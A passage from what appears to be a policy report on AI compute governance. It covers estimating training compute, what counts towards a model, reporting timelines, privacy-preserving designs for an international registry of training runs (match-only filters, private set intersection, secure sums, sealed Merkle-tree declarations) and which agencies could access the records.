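There are two ways to estimate the size of a run. The hardware method, already used for the invented run in Narvik, multiplies the chips' peak speed by their total running time and the share of the peak they reached. If the provider knows only that this share was between 20 and 60 per cent, the invoice for 288 million chip-hours gives between 2.1 × 10²⁶ and 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations, with the true figure of 4.1 × 10²⁶ in the middle. Both ends of the range are above the 10²⁶ threshold, so the provider could report the run with confidence. The method leaves real doubt only about runs within a factor of two or three of the threshold.

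The architecture method starts from the model. A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token passes through the model forwards, to make a prediction, and then backwards, to correct the parameters. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four. That gives

total operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

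Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation, which accounts for the length of the training texts and gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. By that measure, the simple formula's result is about 6 per cent too low. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent ones do, only those parameters go into the formula.

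For 23 models with enough published detail to apply both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both, and that the regulator compare an average of the two with the threshold. Their main text uses the geometric mean, but their annex uses the harmonic mean, and the choice can change the result. For example, a run with estimates of 8.5 × 10²⁵ and 1.19 × 10²⁶ has a geometric mean just above 10²⁶ and a harmonic mean just below it. A joint database can avoid the problem by storing both estimates and leaving the averaging to national law.

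A compute provider can't use the architecture method, because it doesn't know the customer's model. It has to work from chip-hours and, for a better figure, measurements of how busy the chips were and how much data passed between them. Erben and colleagues point out that these measurements are limited, because present tools cannot separate two programs that share a chip and because some component fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips. They advise regulators to accept averages for the whole cluster rather than ask for a log from every chip.

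Developers also have to estimate compute. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the Thomson family of language models, gives a compute count based on the Commission's guidelines, with a separate calculation for each block of identical chips. The developers measured how efficiently the chips ran while training the smaller model and used those figures to estimate the larger model's compute. Even a careful filing from a developer with full access to its own machines may therefore include an assumption about what share of their peak speed the chips reached.

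### Telling training from other work

Chip-hours show how much a customer computed, but the provider still has to work out whether the customer was training a model. According to Erben and colleagues, the simplest clue is the equipment. A customer who keeps tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for a long period is probably training a large model, because serving a finished model to users can be spread over smaller sites. A provider that wants more certainty can analyse patterns of activity in the cluster, using either fixed rules or a program trained to recognise different kinds of work.

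Heim and colleagues think such methods are likely to be feasible with data that providers largely collect already, but they say it is still an open problem to make the methods robust against customers who disguise their work. Even honest customers are becoming harder to classify. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from a score for each attempt, so the chips spend much of their time producing answers, as they do when serving the public.

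The form should let providers record uncertainty about whether a job is training. A provider might, for example, classify a job as training, probable training or unknown, and the developer, who knows the answer, would confirm or correct the entry. Without an option like this, providers would have to guess, and the agency could not tell which entries were guesses.

### What belongs to a run

Even if everyone agrees on what the chips did, people can disagree about how much of it to attribute to a particular model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting everything a developer spends on a project, including failed attempts and the creation of training data. It exempts materials that others have released for free and work done only to reduce risks to society. Erben and colleagues count only computation that directly changes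 the finished model's parameters or produces training material tailored to the model in its current state.

The two groups differ because they have different concerns. Casper and colleagues expect developers to move work into whichever category a rule exempts. Their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct costs of less than 6 million dollars for its model V3. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learnt. Erben and colleagues care more about whether the count tracks the model's abilities and can be measured. They think an abandoned experiment adds to a company's general knowledge, much as a published paper does, and does not belong to any one model.

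A hypothetical project shows how much the total depends on the counting method. The narrow count follows Erben and the broad count follows Casper. All figures are in units of 10²⁵ operations.

| Part of the project | Performed | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's attempts | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Training to refuse criminal requests | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
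| Reusable training text written by an older model | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Abandoned training runs | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **13.7** | **9.2** | **13.5** |

With a threshold of 10²⁶, the project is exempt under the narrow count and covered under the broad one. A provider that hosted the whole project would see the total, 13.7, but could not divide it into the five rows. For a regulator deciding whether a model falls under a law, the broad count has the advantage that a developer gains little by relabelling its work. But it suits a database of runs poorly, because it adds up work that may have taken place over a year in several countries.

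A simpler arrangement is to record each large computation separately, with its dates and cluster, and let the agency add them up. The database would then not need a shared rule for which computations count towards a model. A link between records would show when one run continued another. Casper and colleagues would also require the developer to submit an itemised report that justifies every exemption. The national regulator could keep this report and consult it if the provider's total differed greatly from the developer's.

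### Hard cases

Both counts include reinforcement learning, and they have to. Erben and colleagues illustrate why with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learnt the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while learning from it took only 10¹¹, so a rule that counted only the learning step would have missed more than 99 per cent of the work. Language models are moving in this direction. DeepSeek spent about a fifth of R1's compute on the stages after the main training, and *Thomson*'s developers even counted 32 additional chips that only scored the model's answers. If reinforcement learning takes place months later on another cluster, it needs its own record, linked to the first.

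**Synthetic data.** Developers often train a model on text that another model has written. The narrow count excludes the compute used to generate this text if other developers could reuse the text. That is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, since one of its explanatory recitals lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count towards a model's compute. It is also hard to establish how much compute to include. A developer may generate a hundred answers and keep the best one, and Erben and colleagues ask whether the other ninety-nine should count. The question hardly arises in a run record, as long as generating the text is not itself called training. A provider might see only a customer running a finished model very intensively.

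**Abandoned runs.** A run that crosses the reporting line belongs in the database even if the developer discards the result, because the record describes the computation. Nobody knows at the start which runs will fail. Deleting the record afterwards would also make it easy for a developer to declare a run abandoned and continue it later under another name. It is simple to mark the record "abandoned" instead.

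**Fine-tuning.** Companies often train an existing model further. According to Freshfields' summary of the Commission's guidelines, a company that does this becomes the resulting model's provider under the Act if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

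Suppose a company downloads a free model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and trains it further with another 5 × 10²⁵. This is a sixth of the original, so the company does not become the provider. Californian law counts the original training and the later changes together, which makes 3.5 × 10²⁶. Under the principles of Casper and colleagues, the company would count only its own 5 × 10²⁵, because somebody else released the original for free. All three answers are reasonable for their purposes. Any of them can be worked out from a run record that gives the size of the new computation and links to the original, provided that somebody recorded the original.

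**Heavy use after training.** A finished model can often do better if it "thinks" for longer or tries a problem many times. Ansari argues that a developer might use this to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations while using only 10²⁴ for training. The figures are illustrative, not experimental, but it is plausible that more computing after training can make up for some of the training itself. Ansari adds that the EU, US and British thresholds all exclude compute used after training. A register of runs would also leave it out. The cluster record would help a little, since it would show the total capacity available to a company for any purpose.

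The cluster form should ask which other sites the owner operates together with this one, because training spread over many sites weakens any trigger based on the size of a single site. The executive order covered only machines in a single data centre. The Commerce Department's definition, as summarised by Freshfields, refers to machines linked by a fast network and does not mention a single site.

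Governments are very unlikely to list military clusters in a shared database. European law already has similar exemptions. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Energy Efficiency Directive exempts data centres that serve only defence and civil protection. Commercial clusters that an army rents for part of the year are harder to handle. The database could keep the cluster record, since it concerns a private company, and leave out the army's runs. Members could also, for example, declare the combined computing speed of their exempt clusters once a year, without addresses, so that the others would know roughly how much was missing, though some states would refuse even that.

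### Before, during or after

An early record gives an agency time to ask questions, but the details may still change. According to Erben and colleagues, three to twelve months before training a developer knows roughly how large the model will be and how much compute it can get. Two to six weeks before, small-scale experiments have tested the design. Once the developer has committed its chips and settled the configuration, it can predict the run's total compute well. Erben and colleagues recommend notification at this point, with further filings when training ends and when the model is final. Their summary puts this point three to four weeks before training, but a later table puts it between a few days and two weeks before.

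Rules differ on when developers must report. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this duty applies while the model is still being developed. The Commerce Department's proposal would have required companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company with something to report in one quarter would have had to keep reporting for the next seven.

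Filing by event works better for a joint database than filing every quarter, which is convenient for companies but would be slow. A developer that changed its plans just after a quarterly filing could complete a run of two or three months before anyone received the next report. With filing by event, the Toronto company would have made an entry for the Narvik run in January 2026, when it reserved the cluster. The provider would have confirmed the start on 3 February, and both would have filed their totals soon after 14 May. An interim figure in March would have shown whether the run was growing beyond its plan.

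The January filing would have let the Canadian agency ask about safety tests while the company could still change its plans, but it is also the one a competitor would most like to see. The May figure comes too late to prevent anything, but it is the most accurate, and an agency needs it to add up runs from different countries. If members don't trust each other enough to share plans, they could start by sharing only finished runs and still find developers who failed to declare a run.

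Erben and colleagues expect some developers to update their models continuously, which conflicts with the assumption so far that training has a beginning and an end. They suggest that notification should then be due when a developer commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. The database could replace start and end dates with a rolling twelve-month total for each developer and cluster.

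### Revising the thresholds

A fixed compute threshold quickly becomes outdated. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold each year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold in about a year and a half. A threshold that covers only the leading developers today would soon cover many others, which is a reason to raise it. But better methods let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. The choice depends on whether the regulator wants to watch the most advanced models or every model with a certain level of ability.

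The threshold could follow a formula, such as a tenth of the largest known run. Alternatively, officials could review it at fixed intervals, or a permanent expert body could adjust it whenever the evidence called for it. Erben and colleagues recommend reviews twice a year and tentatively prefer a permanent body to conduct them. Casper and colleagues recommend quarterly or half-yearly updates and a separate threshold based on cost.

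The members would have to negotiate a formula only once, and the database would contain the figure it needs. However, Erben and colleagues warn that leading developers could influence such a threshold through what they disclose and when. A company with one enormous run could raise the threshold for everybody. A body with a mandate to adjust the threshold within agreed limits seems safer, provided it publishes its reasons and gives companies time to adapt, since many plan their training several months ahead.

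The database's reporting threshold can change independently of the legal thresholds. Erben and colleagues would lower a legal threshold only as a last resort, because every model it covers becomes subject to evaluations and other duties. A database entry requires only a short form, so members could keep the reporting threshold low for longer and raise it when there were too many records for their officials to use.

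## Where the data would be held and how it would be matched

After a provider files its form with its own government, that government could send the record to an international body, keep it until another country asks for it, or share it abroad only in disguised form. The choice determines what officials in other countries can find and how much each member reveals to them.

The earlier example of a run split between providers in countries B and C is useful again for comparing the options. The developer, here called Larkfield, is based in country A. Each half of the run took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, below the threshold of 10²⁶, but both B and C record every run above 5 × 10²⁵. An official in A wants to know how much training Larkfield has done abroad in the past year.

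Of the four designs below, the central store follows the registry that Behrens and colleagues proposed. The linked national registers resemble the exchange between allied governments that Heim and colleagues sketched. The other two come from financial investigations and nuclear arms control, and this report applies them to AI training as an illustration.

### A central store

The provider in B files its record, and B's agency sends a copy to an international body. C's agency does the same. The official in A logs in to the body's database, searches for "Larkfield" and sees two entries with their dates, clusters and sizes. The sizes add up to 1.2 × 10²⁶.

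The official doesn't have to think to look up Larkfield. Because all the records are in one place, the body's staff can add up every developer's runs each night and alert the home country when a total crosses its threshold. This is easier than under any other design. But the staff can also see every member's records and which companies each agency looks up, and so could anyone who broke in. A state that withdraws can stop filing immediately, but the body still has its old records, and the state has to trust the staff to delete every copy.

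Geelhoed and Hoving (2021), in *Enhanced Exchange of Information in Financial Investigations*, compare decentralised networks with central databases such as the Schengen Information System, which supports border controls in the European Union. They object that a central database may contain too much, because the rights that decide who can access which records may be too generous. It may also contain too little, because each agency chooses what to upload without knowing what a foreign partner needs.

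FCInet, the decentralised network that Geelhoed and Hoving studied, funded their research, but the first objection is still convincing. The second objection matters less for AI training, because a rule that lists the fields and sets a reporting threshold leaves an agency little to decide.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also includes a global registry in its plan for halting training above a compute threshold. The registry is one of a set of tools for tracking chips, components and users through the supply chain.

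### National registers that answer queries

In this design, B and C keep their records in their own countries. The official in A doesn't know where Larkfield has trained, so in a network of eight countries, the official has to send the request to all seven partners. Five reply that they have nothing, B and C each send an entry, and the official adds up the two figures.

Investigators already work like this through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure for requesting information from another country's authorities. Geelhoed and Hoving describe its drawbacks. Every authority has to decide on the request and pass it through several steps, which can take a long time. Officials make a formal request only if they have reason to believe that the other country has relevant information. If they ask many countries, they inform many authorities about a suspect who does not concern those authorities.

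Automatic replies would remove the delay, but all seven partners would still learn that A is asking about Larkfield, and five of them would have no use for that information. A could hide its interest by asking about all its developers every month, though its partners would then have a complete list of them.

There is no central host to break into, and a thief who got into B's register would find only B's records and a log of other countries' queries. If B withdraws, it disconnects its register. Its partners keep the answers they already have but can't look up anything else in it, including B's half of the split run if nobody had asked about it.

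### Match or no match

An official could also check for a match without showing the partners a name. European financial intelligence units, the national offices that analyse reports of suspicious transactions, do this through a network called FIU.net. Tax and financial-crime investigators can do the same through FCInet, which the Dutch and British tax authorities started. Both networks use software called ma3tch.

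To apply the method to compute, B's agency would select the names of developers with runs above the reporting line. The software would put the names into a standard format, calculate a set of characteristics from each, and merge the characteristics of all the names into one string of ones and zeros, called a filter. B's agency would send the filter to A, where the official would put Larkfield's name through the same calculation and check whether all its characteristics were in the filter. If any were missing, the name would not be on B's list, at least not in that form.

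Geelhoed and Hoving give a much simplified example with three suspects. Seven numbers describe each suspect, such as how many times the letter N appears in the record. The filter marks only which numbers between 1 and 30 occur among the three suspects taken together, not whose they are, so nobody can simply read one person's record back out of it.

The official in A finds Larkfield in the filters from B and C. Neither B nor C learns about the match unless A requests details. A match contains no figures, but since B and C list only runs above 5 × 10²⁵, two true matches mean a total above 10²⁶, which is enough reason to ask for the full records. If the reporting threshold were 10²⁵, two true matches would establish only that the total was above 2 × 10²⁵, and the agencies would need separate filters for runs of different sizes.

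A match may also be false, because two different names can have the same characteristics. The software lets the sender make false matches more frequent to protect its data. Geelhoed and Hoving mention settings from 1 false match in 1,000 tests to 1 in 7. Suppose A tests 40 developers against filters from seven partners, which makes 280 tests. A should expect about one false match every four rounds at the first setting and 40 per round at the second. Following up 40 false matches per round would take more work than the system saves.

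A filter would also hide the identities of AI developers less well than those of criminal suspects, because few companies could afford a very large run and most of them are publicly known. According to Geelhoed and Hoving, nobody who intercepts a filter can deduce which data went into it. But a thief who also had the software could test a few hundred company names and get a list of likely customers, including some false matches.

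The sender decides which data go into a filter and who receives it, as FCInet explains on its website. The sender can also replace or delete the filter later. If B withdraws, it deletes its filters from the network, and its partners keep only the matches they have noted.

### Europol and FIU.net

Even a network without a central database needs an operator with the legal powers to run it, as FIU.net showed. The network began operating in 2002, and Europol, the EU's police agency, took it into its own systems in January 2016. In December 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, found that Europol's technical administration of FIU.net broke the regulation that governs the agency.

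The regulation limits the categories of people whose data Europol may process. The EDPS's *Opinion 5/2020* (2020) explains that, for the processing to be lawful, everyone involved in a suspicious transaction would have had to count as a suspect, and Europol could not consistently ensure that they did. The EDPS banned the arrangement but suspended the ban until 19 December 2020, so that another body could take over without interrupting the exchange.

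Geelhoed and Hoving (2021) name the European Commission as the operator of the EU's platform for sharing financial crime intelligence. An upgraded version went live in February 2025 and still offers match-only searches, according to IFC Review's *EU financial crime intelligence sharing platform upgrade goes live*. Power, in *Europe’s AML Coordination Problem Has a Platform Now*, expects the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority to take over the platform.

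Most fields in a compute record describe companies, which EU data-protection law does not cover. The law would still apply to the names of the people who ultimately own a developer, even in disguised form, because Geelhoed and Hoving conclude that a filter based on people's names is itself personal data. An AI database would therefore need a treaty or law that names the operator and states whose data the operator may process.

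FIU.net is good evidence that governments will accept match-only exchange, but weaker evidence that the method catches many offenders. Geelhoed and Hoving call it a success, but they cite an EU directive that promotes its use rather than a count of solved cases. The EDPS also cites the Commission's 2019 finding that recurrent technical difficulties had reduced both information exchange and matching.

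### Private set intersection

Heim and colleagues want compute providers to compare usage data without exposing their customers, partly because sharing such details could raise antitrust problems, but they do not specify a method. Cryptographers have developed several. One of them, private set intersection, serves the same purpose as the filter and protects better against guessing.

Two parties can compare lists of names so that at least one of them learns which names are on both, while neither sees the rest of the other's list. In a common version, both parties lock each name, as if putting two padlocks on a box, and the result is the same whichever party locks it first. A locks its names and sends them to B, which adds its own lock and sends them back. B also locks its names and sends them to A, which adds the second lock. A can then compare the two lists of double-locked names. A name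 on both lists looks the same in each, and A can't unlock B's other names.

The "lock" is a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In a simplified version, each party raises a number to a secret power, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder. In this example, the number 3 stands for Larkfield, A's secret power is 5 and B's is 7. B also has another customer, represented by the number 4.

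| Name | First lock | Second lock |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield, from A's list | A turns 3 into 13 | B turns 13 into 9 |
| Larkfield, from B's list | B turns 3 into 2 | A turns 2 into 9 |
| Other customer, from B's list | B turns 4 into 8 | A turns 8 into 16 |

The number 9 appears on both lists, so A knows that B has a record of Larkfield. The 16 matches nothing, and A can't tell what it stands for. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can find the secret powers by trial and error.

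With a filter, the recipient can test as many names as it likes in private. With this method, B must add its lock to every name A wants to test, so B can count the names and refuse an unreasonably long list.

### Adding up without showing the figures

A list of matches does not include amounts, but secure summation lets several parties calculate a total without revealing what each contributed. B's and C's figures for Larkfield are each 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and A's is 0 because Larkfield trained nothing at home.

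Each country splits its figure into three shares, one for each country. It picks the first two at random and chooses the third so that the shares add up to the figure. All three countries keep only the last two digits of any sum, so 106 counts as 6 and 100 counts as 0.

| | Secret figure | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 0 | 41 | 27 | 32 |
| From B | 6 | 58 | 73 | 75 |
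| From C | 6 | 19 | 64 | 23 |
| **Last two digits of the column's sum** | | **18** | **64** | **30** |

Each country keeps one of its own shares, sends the other two, and then adds the three numbers in its column. B and C send their results, 64 and 30, to A, which adds its own 18 and gets 112. The last two digits are 12, so Larkfield's total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, above A's threshold.

A has seen only one of B's shares, the 58. B's other two shares could combine with it to make any figure from 0 to 99, so A learns nothing about B's figure from the 58 alone. A does learn that B and C together contributed 12, but not how much each contributed. The protection is weak in a small group, though. If A told C the total and admitted entering 0, C could subtract its own 6 and find B's figure. With eight members, seven would have to collude to expose the eighth's figure.

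The members would probably run the sum for every developer on a common list, entering zero for most, so that nobody would know which company had aroused suspicion. Since no foreign official sees the individual entries, members could include runs far below 5 × 10²⁵. A run split between thirteen providers would then be as visible in the total as one split between two, as long as the providers report the small runs to their own governments. As before, a large total might come from two legal models.

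Very little data could be stolen from the exchange itself, although each national register remains a target. If C withdrew, later totals would omit its share, and A would see a total of only 6 for Larkfield.

### Sealed declarations

All these designs assume that states are willing to let partners search their records in some form, but rivals may not be. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, addresses a harder version of this problem. In talks on nuclear disarmament, the United States wants a complete list of North Korea's weapons sites, which North Korea fears could become a list of targets. The paper proposes that North Korea fix the list at the start and reveal it one site at a time.

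A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the file or find two files with the same code. A state can therefore commit itself to a file without showing it by handing over the code, which cryptographers call a commitment.

Philippe and colleagues arrange the sites in a Merkle tree so that the state can open one entry at a time. With a single code for the whole list, it would have to open everything at once. Each site's entry gets a code. The state combines these codes in pairs to calculate new codes, and repeats this until only one is left, which it publishes. To open an entry later, it reveals that entry and the other codes needed to recalculate the published code. The other side does the calculation and checks that the result matches.

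The proposal for North Korea gives each of 151,200 grid points on the map a place in the tree, although North Korea is expected to declare only 100 to 200 sites. Including the empty points lets the state also prove that it declared nothing at a given spot. If the United States suspects a site, it names the coordinates, and North Korea shows whether the site is on the sealed list. If it isn't, a special inspection follows.

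A tree of training runs could be organised by developer instead of by map point. Suppose the members give each developer a number between 0 and 1,023, and B deposits the top code of its register every quarter. The official in A asks B to open Larkfield's entry. B sends the entry, which shows 6 × 10²⁵ operations, together with ten neighbouring codes for A to check against the deposit. C does the same, and neither country reveals anything about another developer.

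Until B opens an entry, the other members have only a short code, and so does anyone who steals it. The deposit keeps B from quietly rewriting its records once A starts asking questions, but it detects nothing by itself. If B refuses to open the entry, A learns only that B refused. If B withdraws, the unopened entries stay sealed, as Philippe and colleagues wanted for a state that fears the talks will collapse.

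Each entry in the compute records must include a long random number, because an official could otherwise guess likely entries, calculate their codes and look for a match. Philippe and colleagues also let each side choose a hash function it trusts and combine the functions, so that the codes stay secure if one function has a weakness. Researchers exposed such a weakness in SHA-1, an older function, by producing two different documents with the same code.

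*Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had earlier suggested an escrow for warhead inventories. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a version without a treaty partner. A state declares its missile silos in protected form, a public random number generator picks some of them, and satellites confirm that they are empty. The satellite check would not work for AI, because satellites can't observe what chips compute. All three are proposals, so there is much less practical experience with the sealed design than with match-only exchange.

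### What cryptography leaves unsolved

Secret inputs make it easier to lie. If C enters 0 for Larkfield instead of 6, the total is 6 and A sees nothing wrong. If C enters 94, the three figures add up to 100, which counts as 0, so C has erased B's contribution as well as its own.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more, can stop the second trick. Each country could prove that its figure lies between, say, 0 and 20. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, combine such proofs with commitments to show that a state is keeping to treaty limits without revealing its warhead data. But the false 0 would still pass, because it is within the range of 0 to 20. If C had deposited a sealed copy of an honest register, opening it would expose the lie. If the provider never reported the run to C, however, the register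 and the sum would agree but both be wrong.

Private set intersection has a similar weakness on the asker's side. A could also list hundreds of companies it has no reason to ask about. B can limit the length of the list but can't see which companies are on it.

Someone who repeats a query can also learn more than any single answer reveals. If A calculates Larkfield's total with C taking part and again without C, the results are 12 and 6, so A learns that C's figure is 6. Repetition also weakens filters. If a filter wrongly matches 1 in 7 of the names that are not in the data, a single match may well be false. But if each new filter makes fresh errors, such a name has only a 1 in 343 chance of matching three filters in a row. A sender that issues new filters to keep its data up to date therefore removes most of the uncertainty that the false matches were meant to create.

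The members can reduce the problem by calculating totals once a quarter, always with the same participants, and revealing only whether a total exceeds the threshold. Revealing only that takes more complicated cryptography than the sum above. The quarterly schedule also means that urgent cases would still require an ordinary request.

### Numbers for firms, clusters and runs

The split run will be detected only if B and C record it under the same developer. An official doing an ordinary search will notice that "Larkfield Ltd" and "Larkfield Limited" are probably one company, but an exact cryptographic match treats them as different names. The ma3tch software corrects for capital letters, word order and special characters, and it can allow for variant spellings. Geelhoed and Hoving point out that this tolerance produces more false matches. The software also can't recognise a suspect under an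 unrelated alias.

Identifying each firm by a shared code avoids the spelling problem. The financial industry already uses one, the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier, which a company can use in every country. Its public record can also name the company's direct and ultimate parents. But these links follow accounting rules, so a shell company not included in Larkfield's accounts would look independent.

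To catch it, the provider has to find out who controls the customer and record that company's number too. Heim and colleagues consider the problem of linking cloud accounts to real people and companies unsolved, and they warn that AI-generated documents may make it harder. They also note that few customers buy compute on this scale, so providers can check each one thoroughly.

Records of **subsidiaries** need a date as well as a parent company. Suppose Larkfield bought the company that rented the cluster in B just after that half of the run had ended. If B records the parent at the time of the run and C records the current parent, the two halves would appear under different owners. Each record could list the parent on the date of the run and add any later changes. For a secure sum, all members would also have to use the same list of parents and subsidiaries.

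The country where a cluster is located could issue its number, which would stay the same if the owner sells the cluster. If the owner merges two clusters, the new entry would list the old numbers. Map coordinates are less suitable because each square on the North Korean grid measures about 1.15 by 0.89 miles, so several clusters in a district full of data centres could share a square.

A run could get its number from the developer's home agency when the developer gives notice. The developer would pass the number to every provider it uses, and the run would keep the same number if it continued in another country. Larkfield would not ask for a number. But if the members required providers to report large jobs without one, the missing number would itself be a warning sign.

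Run numbers also prevent double counting. The developer and the provider may file records of the same run in different countries. If Canada and Norway each entered the hypothetical Narvik run in a secure sum, its 4.1 × 10²⁶ operations would be counted as 8.2 × 10²⁶. The members could remove duplicates by run number or agree that only the country with the cluster enters the figure.

### Choosing between the designs

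For a few close allies, a central store seems the best choice if they can protect it, since it would let them find the most and needs no unusual technology. A wider group would do better to keep the records in national registers and calculate totals for each developer every quarter. Sealed copies of the registers could be added from the start at little cost, and may be the only option rivals would accept. All of these options first require a common set of company identification numbers.

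| Design | What the official in A finds | What others learn | What a breach exposes | If a state withdraws | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central store | Both runs in detail, even without prior suspicion | The operator sees all records and searches | Every member's records | The operator still has the old records | Published proposal for AI |
| National registers that answer queries | Both runs in detail, if A asks | Partners see whom A asks about | One country's records and its log of queries | Partners keep earlier answers | Outline in a published proposal; legal assistance |
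| Match-only, with filters | Two probable matches, no figures | Nothing, until A follows up | Names that a thief can guess and test | It deletes its filters; partners keep the matches they noted | FIU.net and FCInet |
| Match-only, with private set intersection and secure sums | Two matches and a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ | The length of A's list of names | Almost nothing beyond the national registers | Later totals lack its share | Illustration using known cryptography |
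| Sealed declarations | Each country's entry, once that country opens it | A short code, until the state opens an entry | Nothing readable in the deposit | Unopened entries stay sealed | Proposals for nuclear arms control |

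## Who could see the data, and for what purposes

In every design, an official in one country can eventually learn which company trained a large model in another country. Companies and governments would accept this more readily if only enforcement agencies could consult the records, and only to enforce rules on AI. But other offices in those agencies' governments will also want the records, and some have legal powers to obtain them.

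### Which agencies qualify

A public body counts as an enforcement agency only if it has legal power to investigate or sanction breaches of rules on AI or compute. The table applies this test to five kinds of body.

| Body | Does it qualify? | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| AI regulator | Yes | Some countries have none at national level |
| Export-control office | Yes, since limits on chip sales are rules on compute | It may use the records against a rival's companies |
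| Safety institute without powers | No | Its staff may understand the records best |
| Competition authority | No, unless it also enforces rules on AI | It would like to know who rents from whom |
| Intelligence service | No | It may be able to compel the others |

The European Commission qualifies as an AI regulator because it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. The US equivalent is harder to identify. California's attorney general enforces that state's AI law but can't commit the country to a data exchange, and no federal law has replaced the revoked executive order. The clearest federal candidate is therefore the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security.

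That choice would worry some partners. Egan and Heim wanted the Commerce Department to run their customer checks, and suggested new export rules that would deny large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations under export restrictions. Heim and colleagues would have the same department manage AI risks and promote the industry. A Norwegian agency might share a record to expose an undeclared run and later find that American officials had used the record to cut off a customer or help an American competitor.

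The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but is not a regulator, so it does not qualify for the right to search the database. Its staff could still help an agency judge whether a run is unusual, and the agency could show a particular record to a named adviser there for that purpose.

A competition authority has strong powers but usually enforces other rules. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, so a competition authority and an AI regulator could both be interested in the same deal. But the competition authority can demand the contracts from the companies. If it could also search the database, any compute report might become evidence in a merger case, and companies would have more reason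 to resist reporting.

An intelligence service does not qualify as a user of the database because its job is to gather information, not to enforce rules on AI. But a service left off the list of users could still get the records if domestic law lets it order a listed agency to hand them over.

The members could avoid most arguments about the definition by listing the offices in an annex to their agreement, along with the purposes for which each may use the data. An export-control office might then be allowed to search for undeclared training runs but not for parties to add to the Entity List.

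### One request from start to finish

Suppose the Canadian agency suspects that the Toronto company from the Narvik example has trained a large model without declaring it. The procedure below is an illustration, based mainly on practice in finance.

On 9 June 2026 an official enters the company's name, a case number, the legal duty the company may have breached and the grounds for suspicion. The system does not run a search without these entries. They define the purpose of the request, and under purpose limitation Canada may use the answer only for that purpose. For example, Canada could not use it to check whether the company had deducted the Norwegian rent from its taxes.

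Access comes in tiers. At first, the official sees only that the company has completed a run above 10²⁶ operations in Norway. The inquiry could stop there if the company had declared the run, but it hasn't, so a supervisor approves access to the full record, which gives the dates, the cluster and the total number of operations. The invoices supporting that total stay with the Norwegian agency, which releases them only on written request.

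The system adds each step to a query log, with the official's name, the time, the reason and the fields opened. The Canadian agency can't edit the log, and Norway receives the entries that concern its records. Norway can then see whether Canada is asking for more than it should, but it also learns whom Canada is investigating. Match-only queries hide this from Norway, which makes them harder to oversee.

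In July Canada's competition authority hears about the case and asks for a copy. Sharing it would be onward use (use by another body or for another purpose), so the official needs Norway's consent. Norway refuses because the competition case is unrelated to declarations. In August prosecutors ask for the record so they can charge the company with failing to declare the run, and Norway agrees.

At the end of the year, an auditor who works for neither agency compares the query log with the case files. The auditor finds that an October search for the Toronto company's data was logged under the number of an unrelated case. The official who made the search had applied for a job at the company. The system allowed the search because the case number was genuine.

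### Rules for financial intelligence units

Financial intelligence units, such as those that use FIU.net, have exchanged sensitive records for three decades. Under the current charter of their association, the Egmont Group (2025), members share information freely for analysis, keep it confidential, and need the supplier's consent before using it for anything else.

The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) set detailed rules that bind all members. A unit that asks for information must give its reason and, as far as possible, the intended use. The other unit may refuse if the requesting unit can't protect the information or doesn't cooperate in return. If other national authorities can search a unit's database, the unit must store foreign information so that those authorities see only what the sender has agreed to let them see. A compute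 agency inside a large ministry would need to limit the rest of the ministry's access to foreign information in the same way.

The consent requirement is weaker than it seems, because a financial intelligence unit that names the police in its request may assume consent to pass the answer to them unless the supplier explicitly refuses. The supplier should refuse only on limited grounds, such as harm to a criminal investigation. This rule suits money laundering, because the units exist largely to get evidence to investigators. But requests about compute would be far fewer, and a careless disclosure could benefit a competitor, so it would make sense to treat silence as a refusal.

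In a brochure, the Egmont Group (2025) also tells units to avoid "fishing expeditions", and under the principles a unit that sends one request to several countries has to explain why the request concerns all of them. These rules are hard to reconcile with a database whose main attraction is that it can reveal a split run nobody suspected, because adding up every developer's runs each night means searching all developers without grounds for suspecting any of them.

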